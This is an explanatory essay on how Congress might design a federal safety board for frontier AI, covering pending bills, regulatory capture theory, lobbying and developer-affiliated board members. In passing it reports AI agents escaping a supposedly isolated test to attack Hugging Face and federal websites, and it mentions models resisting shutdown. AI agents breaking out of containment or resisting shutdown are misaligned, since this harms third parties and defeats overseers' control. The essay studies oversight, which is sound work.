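# Designing a federal safety board for frontier AI: expertise, conflicts of interest and regulatory capture

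## What a safety board is, and where federal oversight stands in December 2026

A federal safety board for frontier AI would be a group of appointed members who decide or advise together on the risks of the most capable AI systems. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States has no such board. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train these models at the greatest scale and sell them as chatbots, programming tools and "agents", which carry out tasks on a computer with little human supervision. Several bills before Congress in 2026 would set up some kind of overseer for these companies, but their sponsors disagree about who it should be, what it should be able to order and which department should house it. All of the bills face the same difficulty, because many of the people best able to judge these systems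 work for the companies that build them.

Some lawmakers define frontier models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require federal testing above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. State laws in California, New York and Illinois also use compute, according to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, uses capability instead. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health and safety.

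The choice affects whether an overseer needs access to the model. A company can report its training compute from its own records without showing anyone the model, but checking whether a model meets a capability test requires running the test, and whoever runs it needs access to the model.

### What outsiders cannot see

Testing a model can require more access than the public has. The public uses the released version, usually with filters that block dangerous requests. An evaluator testing for the worst a model can do needs a version without those filters, and needs it before release if the results are to affect the release. Some tests also require the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Warner's bill would require developers to hand over the weights, along with the configuration files and software needed to run them.

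Test methods are scarce too. A model can fail a task because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, so a low score may reflect a weak test. Developers run such tests constantly but keep much of what they learn to themselves. Once a good test is published, developers can train their models for it, and attackers may learn what to try.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has argued that the country has had no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes his bill, which would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as stolen weights or a model that resists shutdown. Moran was promoting his own bill, but a case from September fits his account. The New Indian Express's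 *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed the company's internal safety tests. People outside the company learned of the results after it had acted on them. No federal rule would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the results if it had interpreted them differently and released the model.

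### Advisory, investigative and regulatory boards

The word "board" covers bodies with very different powers.

An advisory board studies a question and makes recommendations, which the agency it serves may ignore. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, for instance, reviews the safety of nuclear plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

An investigative board works out why something went wrong and publishes what it finds. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for plane crashes. It can demand evidence, but it cannot order an airline to change anything.

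A regulatory or standard-setting board makes rules that bind the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is one, and nobody may operate a commercial reactor without its license.

The choice of members matters more when a board can make binding decisions. If a company's engineer gives slanted advice on an advisory board, the agency can reject it, but on a licensing board the same engineer would vote on rules that bind both the engineer's employer and its competitors. Warner's bill would create an advisory board. Its members would design tests and best practices, while the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive the models and the Attorney General would enforce the duty to provide them.

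### What exists now

The nearest thing to a federal overseer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration created the center as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never authorized it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out, so it exists at the discretion of the executive branch.

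CAISI evaluates models that companies choose to share with it. In August 2024, under its old name, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI cannot require a developer to submit a model, and it cannot delay a release if it finds problems.

CAISI is also small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and said that nobody could yet know the right amount.

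The current terms for showing unreleased models to the government come from an order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), several agencies had 60 days to build a procedure that runs as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
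2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

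Every step depends on the developer's consent. By its own terms, the order also cannot be read as authorizing any mandatory license, preclearance or permit. Its scope is narrower than some summaries suggest. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not count as "covered" on that ground. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. NIST has only a consulting role, and the text does not mention CAISI. The developers wanted more from Washington than the order gave them. Barely a day after the signing, they were lobbying Congress harder about state AI laws, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

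In the same month, the administration imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to limit another release to vetted partners. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Even without a statutory overseer, the government can move from a request to a shutdown within weeks, and it has no settled procedure for either.

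On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. On October 4, he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Congress has passed no law that defines the force or gives it powers over developers.

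Over the summer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly talked with the AI industry about a body like FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The law firm King & Spalding mentions those reports in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July 11 and 13, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It had been testing their cyber skills in an environment it believed was isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents'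 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies.

The victim went public four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, so a rule requiring companies to report what they know would not alone have given the government a report during those four days. This slightly complicates the usual use of these events as an argument for such a rule. An overseer would have needed its own means of monitoring, or staff able to question, before the test began, how OpenAI had isolated the agents.

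Members of Congress responded quickly. Lawmakers from both parties proposed bills, particularly after the Hugging Face attack, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. On September 16, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. The heads of several large developers also called for more government oversight, but the president and the Republican leadership were reluctant, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and Johnson said that Congress could not rush legislation.

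The summer's incidents added urgency to the bills and gave sponsors a concrete example to cite, but work on the bills had already begun. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs in September 2025, and Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of their framework on June 4, more than a month before the attack.

### The bills

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The only enacted statute in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm updated on August 3, deals with sexual images that people publish without the subject's consent. The main proposals for a federal overseer are these:

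| Bill | Lead sponsors | Body | Host agency | Last recorded step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | Warner (D) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Board | NIST, in Commerce | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Under secretary for AI security, who could license private assessors | Commerce | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan was reworking the text in November 2026 |
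| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Advanced AI Evaluation Program | Energy | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte (R) | CAISI, on a statutory footing | NIST, in Commerce | House Science Committee approved it 29–0, June 2026; no floor vote by mid-September |

Only Warner's bill would create a board in the strict sense, and it had no cosponsors by August, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*. Another Senate bill, S. 3952, would also establish a center at NIST by statute, mostly for voluntary work on standards and testing, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

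Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined package ready for the House floor in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said at the same event in September, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet."

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried a faster route that month by asking for unanimous consent to advance a bill that would require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request, objecting that the mandate was so broad it could cover search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid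 debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Warner used the same procedure on September 29 for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a different bill from the one in the table. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it, according to Warner's office. Warner said he would keep pushing the bill, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

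Senate negotiators had been drafting a more ambitious bill that would create a legal duty of care for AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those bipartisan talks had also stalled by September 29, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election. At the White House Accord that day, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

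### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 midterm elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the poll asked about the two together, its results can't be used to separate worry about dangerous models from anger about electricity bills.

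Any bill in the table that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsor would have to reintroduce it. Trahan may reintroduce her FRONTIER Act without her Republican partner, Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that he had not signed on to her revisions. The revised bill would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

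The one immediate effect of Democratic control is that Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Democrats have signaled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Congress could therefore obtain some of the developers' private knowledge before creating any board to collect it.

Who in Congress would do this is unsettled. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but some future committee chairs have been lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. On December 1, Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a public position on one. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, with co-chairs from both parties and more than two dozen members, plans to help write bills and advise Congress after incidents, but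 it has no legal powers.

Even with these majorities, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass most laws. The Senate's current rules require 60 votes to end debate on most bills, which means four Republicans. Trump could also veto a bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

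## How an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees

If Congress creates an overseer, that overseer could still end up serving the companies it oversees. Agencies that Congress created to police an industry have sometimes ended up protecting it. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture, in which a public overseer's decisions shift steadily from the public interest towards the industry's. Capture doesn't require bribery, and most explanations of it hold even if every official involved is honest.

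### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule often brings large gains to a few firms and small losses to everyone else. Suppose a rule saves five AI companies $100 million each and costs the public $500 million, or less than $4 for each of some 130 million American households. Each company has good reason to pay lobbyists and lawyers to win the rule, while few households have reason to learn that it exists. Stigler thought that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was state weight limits on trucks, which benefited the railroads.

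The same logic applies to any concentrated interest, including opponents of AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It adds that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies all stand to lose from AI, and that any of them might try to sway a central regulator.

A company can also influence an overseer through what it knows. An agency that cannot run its own tests has to ask the developer how a model behaves, and the developer chooses which results to show and how to explain them. The developer can therefore mislead the agency without making a false statement. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks governments are so far behind that they "often don't know what questions to ask" (quoted in Chalfant 2026, *Debatable*).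 A company can also send officials more technical material than they can check, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture".

An official who might want to work for a developer one day also has a reason not to antagonize it, even if the developer hasn't offered a job.

The law professor James Kwak described a subtler influence, which he called "cultural capture", in an essay on American bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that officials tend to side with people they regard as their own kind, people they look up to and people they know. None of this requires a promise or a payment, so it is hard to write rules against it. Disclosure rules can cover a board member's shares and salary, but they can't usefully cover whom he or she admires.

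Companies can also put pressure on an overseer through Congress, which sets an agency's budget and powers. A firm that fails to persuade the agency can lobby a senator on the committee that funds it, and the agency may lose money or authority even if its staff do everything right. CAISI is very vulnerable to this pressure because it has a small budget and no statute establishing it.

### A test for capture

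Anyone who dislikes a rule can call it capture. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, thought that people did so far too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a volume they edited, they ask an accuser to show the following:

1. **A public interest.** The accuser has to say what policy would serve the public, and give reasons that others can challenge.
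2. **A shift.** The actual policy has moved away from that standard and towards what the industry wants.
3. **Intent and action by the industry.** Companies wanted the shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

A company's support for a rule is not enough to show regulatory capture. For example, a developer and the public may both want stolen model weights reported quickly.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. In strong capture, the industry has distorted the regulation so much that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. In weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the regulation's benefits, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. A weakly captured agency is therefore worth repairing, and abolishing it would make things worse.

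Stigler's examples were mostly industries that wanted more regulation, to keep rivals out. An industry may also want less, and Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where companies weaken the rules or their enforcement.

Even the first step of the test is hard to apply to frontier AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven, and some of the goals conflict. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about catastrophic accidents will disagree about which way a given change has moved policy.

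The second step is also hard, because no federal agency has a record of binding decisions about frontier models that could be checked for drift. For now, one can look for capture only in how officials draft bills and orders, and in what they leave out. The third step is the easiest, because companies lobby fairly openly.

### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024. Their interviewees included a congressional staffer and a former one, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, some of them in Europe. They approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. These are the channels of influence that interviewees named most often:

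| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research and supply the computing power for it | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
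| Media capture | Influence coverage of AI | 7 |

Experts described donations and gifts as an important channel of influence in only four interviews, but they brought up agenda-setting in almost all of them. One expert described companies that prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where officials are at a disadvantage. Another thought that politicians like being close to "the cool tech CEO". These counts partly reflect the list of mechanisms that interviewers showed people before asking which ones mattered. They also measure how often experts mentioned a channel, which may have little to do with how well it works.

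Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. The majority feared what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, which results in weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against their competitors.

Nobody in the study suggested that companies were trying to shape the structure of the overseer. That finding is out of date. In early 2024 there was little structure to shape, but by October 2026 Anthropic had circulated a bill that specifies which department may act against a model and which court must approve the action.

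*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for information capture in the written comments that anyone can usually submit when a federal agency considers a rule or asks for information. It counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 AI-related requests from ten agencies. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence.

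This is decent evidence against one version of the information capture argument, but not the version that matters most for a safety board. A developer's main advantage is what it has not published, such as internal test results, which a count of citations cannot measure. Companies can also make their case in private meetings. Tran and colleagues claim only that comments alone do not amount to information capture, and they did not check whether the comments changed any final rule.

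Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) give a more alarmed account in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and marked 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape the public debate and "elusion of law", their term for violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. They want policymakers to treat the situation as an emergency.

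By Carpenter and Moss's standard, much of what Birhane and colleagues list isn't capture yet. A company can break copyright law without changing what any regulator does. Birhane and colleagues also state that they did not try to measure how far capture has gone, and a count from news articles depends on what journalists chose to cover. Their list is therefore more useful as a guide to what to watch for than as a measure of capture.

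### Lobbying and election money

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on federal lobbying from July to September 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge, gives figures of $2.2 million for the chipmaker Nvidia, $2.1 million for Anthropic and $1.5 million for OpenAI. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, puts the combined total at about $7.5 million, up 61% on a year earlier, and about $37 million since the start of 2024 (POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). The individual filings add up to less than $6 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, so the larger total should be treated with some caution.

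Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), and Google regularly spends over $3 million. Those sums cover all of each company's federal lobbying, of which AI safety may be a small part. OpenAI's filing is more relevant because it lists cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models and mechanisms for safety oversight. It also names the Commerce Department, which would house the overseer under most of the current bills, among the bodies OpenAI contacted. But the filing doesn't show what OpenAI asked for. *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (Exame, 2026) notes that the subjects and sums companies declare don't show whether they supported or opposed a measure, or that any decision changed.

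Election spending is larger, and most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, supports candidates who want faster AI development and a single set of national rules. Opposing groups, some backed by Anthropic, support candidates who want stronger safeguards.

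UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's count from election filings up to October 20. AI groups had spent about $78.5 million on federal candidates, roughly three quarters of it in primaries. Leading the Future spent about $34 million and groups that favor stronger safeguards spent about $39 million, while the breakdown does not assign the rest. Brendan Steinhauser of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". On these figures, he is wrong about election spending, but the money for stronger rules comes partly from a developer, so candidates on either side may end up owing something to a company they would have to oversee.

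The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety bill and then ran for Congress. A Leading the Future committee spent $8.3 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary 35% to 39%. Since the side that spent less won, it is hard to know how much the money affected the result.

After that, the largest networks mostly avoided close races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election seats. Two committees spent a combined $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*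 reports that dozens of Leading the Future's candidates in safer seats won, and that Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September. Donations to likely winners change few elections, but they may help donors get a hearing later.

Stigler's argument assumes that the public isn't paying attention, but in 2026 it partly was. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules. But few voters will ever follow the provisions that determine how strong an overseer is, such as those on who licenses an evaluator or which court hears a request to suspend a model. Concentrated interests probably still have the advantage in shaping those provisions.

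### How 90 days became 30

The test can be applied to Executive Order 14409, the June order on showing unreleased models to the government. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access before release. The White House shelved that version in May, and the final order provides for "up to" 30 days.

CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry members and top presidential advisers had lobbied against the draft as too heavy a burden on American business. It names one adviser, David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's "AI czar", who called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. AI Central's newsletter *Free to Build* (2026) credits lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but it gives no source and CyberScoop mentions neither man, so their role is unconfirmed.

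The companies also had a say in which models the order covers, and CyberScoop describes their influence over the definition as significant. The director of the NSA formally sets the threshold, but nobody measures a model against it unless the developer agrees. Sacks wrote that participants in White House discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and that new version numbers of existing models would not count. If officials follow that reading, someone has to decide what counts as a step-change before any testing begins, and the developer knows the model best.

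The industry clearly wanted a shorter window and lobbied for one, and the window was shortened. It is less clear whether the lobbying caused the change, because the administration had long been among the loudest critics of AI regulation and might have cut the window anyway. Sacks was also both an official and an investor at the time, so it is debatable whether his pressure counts as the industry's.

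The argument is weakest on the public interest, because it is hard to say what the public lost from a shorter testing window. A 90-day window would have given testers more time, but the scheme is voluntary and developers might have ignored it. CyberScoop cites no estimate of how long a proper test takes. Some people outside the industry also did not want a stronger order. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the attempt to avoid mandatory licensing and worried that an administration might use the program to punish companies for political reasons.

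The accusation of capture is plausible but unproven. If it is right, the capture is probably weak, because even a voluntary 30-day window gives the government more than it would have had without an order. It would also be odd for Anthropic to have captured an administration that imposed export controls on its models ten days later.

### When developers write or endorse the bills

In October, after Politico obtained the text of a draft federal bill, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the bill among lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if a disaster were foreseeable and imminent, and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to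 US lawmakers*.

Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and the draft would bar every other agency from suspending one. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

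Anthropic's draft bill would also require developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and it would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*). The June policy framework behind the draft leaves out smaller developers by covering a company with very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

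OpenAI has instead endorsed part of an existing bill. It supports the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, but has not backed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that federal rules should target "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". Vice President JD Vance said that month that he was uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules. The conservative newsletter Amuse on X quotes both men and shares Vance's suspicion, partly on the ground that small developers could not afford the audits.

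One can read all this as companies shaping rules to suit themselves. After June's export controls, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge to be able to block another sudden shutdown, and its draft would allow that. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would give the government more direct authority to halt a dangerous model (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Some of the duties would also cost Anthropic little. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal transparency standard in June 2025, he said that Anthropic already published such information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues had described how a large company can get its existing practices written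 into law, so that its own costs barely change while competitors have to catch up.

The other side also has a reasonable case. Amodei argued for a disclosure law while opposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though the ban would have spared his company a good deal of regulation. He reasoned that companies might stop disclosing voluntarily as their models became more powerful, which is when a legal duty to disclose would matter. In September 2025, Anthropic backed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). The draft federal bill would replace such state rules with federal ones rather than simply remove them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", though "weaker" than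 the FRONTIER Act.

A company's motives alone don't show whether it has captured a law. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a selfish company that obtains a good law has not captured it, and a sincere one may still push a law in a bad direction. It is more useful to ask how the law would have looked without the company's involvement. Reviewing the draft clause by clause would give some evidence. The review would look for duties that would have made Anthropic do something in the past year that it did not already do. If there are hardly any, the draft mostly codifies current practice.

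It would also help to compare what companies say in public with the changes they request in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. Lobbying disclosures can't show this, but marked-up drafts and meeting records could, and a congressional committee with subpoena power could ask for them.

Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act may be a more direct test of whether OpenAI and Anthropic accept real constraints. It leaves room for stricter state laws and provides for audits of recursive self-improvement, both of which would burden the largest developers. If the two companies support these provisions, or at least do not lobby to remove them, it will be easier to believe that they accept such constraints. If they keep praising audits in general while working to remove both provisions, it will seem that they do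 not.

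## The case for a board that seats the developers' own experts

The main reason to give some seats to people who work for the developers is that a board with no members paid by developers might not know enough to do its job, even though it would be harder to capture.

Most knowledge about the newest models is less than a year old, and much of it is unpublished. An engineer who tests unreleased models may know that a standard biology test has become too easy to be informative, or that a filter fails when the user splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. An academic may learn the same thing from a paper a year later, when the company has moved on to another model. Someone who left a developer two years ago would still understand how these companies work but would be out of date on the models.

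A board that lacks this knowledge could set the danger threshold so low that the law covers dozens of ordinary models, or so high that it misses the models Congress was worried about.

Practitioners may also give advice that is easier to follow. Suppose a board wants developers to repeat their safety tests whenever a model changes. Developers change their products constantly, often by adjusting a filter or the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. Someone who does this work could tell the board which changes affect what a model can do. Without that advice, the board might require a full round of tests for a trivial update, or write an exemption so loose that it covers a major one.

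The same engineer could also exaggerate how much the tests cost, and members who have never run one would struggle to notice. Experts from rival companies have some reason to correct each other, but not when the exaggeration suits all of them. So this argument is more convincing if the board also has members from outside the industry who have run similar tests.

The last argument is that companies will share more with a body they sit on and be more willing to follow its advice. This would matter most for a board that cannot demand information. There is little evidence for this, though, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share their models with CAISI without getting a vote over its work. Giving one company a seat could also make its rivals share less. Anthropic, for example, might hesitate to describe an unfixed security weakness to a board that includes an OpenAI engineer.

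### Who would sit on Warner's board

Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, would put both kinds of expert on one board. He introduced it on July 21 in a package of bills announced in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The bill would give the Commerce Secretary 90 days after enactment to set up the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST.

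Five officials would each choose one or more members. They are the director of NIST, the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services from attack. The Commerce Secretary would then add members from outside the federal government, drawn from these groups:

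- leading technical experts who are not affiliated with an AI developer or provider
- leading technical experts who are affiliated with one
- people with expertise in developing tests for AI models
- people with other knowledge that the Secretary thinks would help the board

Warner's bill sets no number for any of these groups, no total size for the board and no cap on affiliated members. A Commerce Secretary could therefore appoint any number of engineers from developers, and arguably none, because the text does not clearly require a member from each group. Two other proposals specify a size. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a five-member board to investigate cyberattacks by AI agents, with members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The Human Dignity and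 Emerging Technologies Act would create an ethics commission of 17 experts in fields that include philosophy, religion, medicine and technology, News From The States reports.

Congress could add a cap, but it would have to word it carefully. The bill doesn't define "affiliated", so it is unclear whether the word covers a professor with a research grant from Google, or a former employee who still owns OpenAI shares. A developer's employee could also join as an expert in testing, because the bill sets no condition on those experts' affiliations. Even the members chosen by the five officials would not have to be government employees, although Warner probably expected them to be, since the bill deals with "nongovernmental experts" in a separate paragraph. A cap would therefore have to count every member with a tie to a developer, regardless of who appointed them or in which category.

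Members would serve for up to three years and could serve one more term of up to three. They would elect a chair for no more than two years, and the bill does not bar them from choosing a developer's employee. The chair would approve any subgroups and would approve the agenda in consultation with a federal officer assigned to the board.

After the first appointments, the board would largely fill its own vacancies. It would hold a vote at least 90 days before a member's term ended. If a member left early, the chair would nominate a replacement from the same group "to the extent practicable", and a majority of members would have to approve the choice. The officials who picked the first members have no stated role in either procedure. If the first Commerce Secretary appointed an industry-friendly board, it could stay that way for years. A later Secretary could perhaps dilute the industry's influence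 by appointing more members, since the bill sets no maximum, but a Secretary who wanted to help the industry could also add members.

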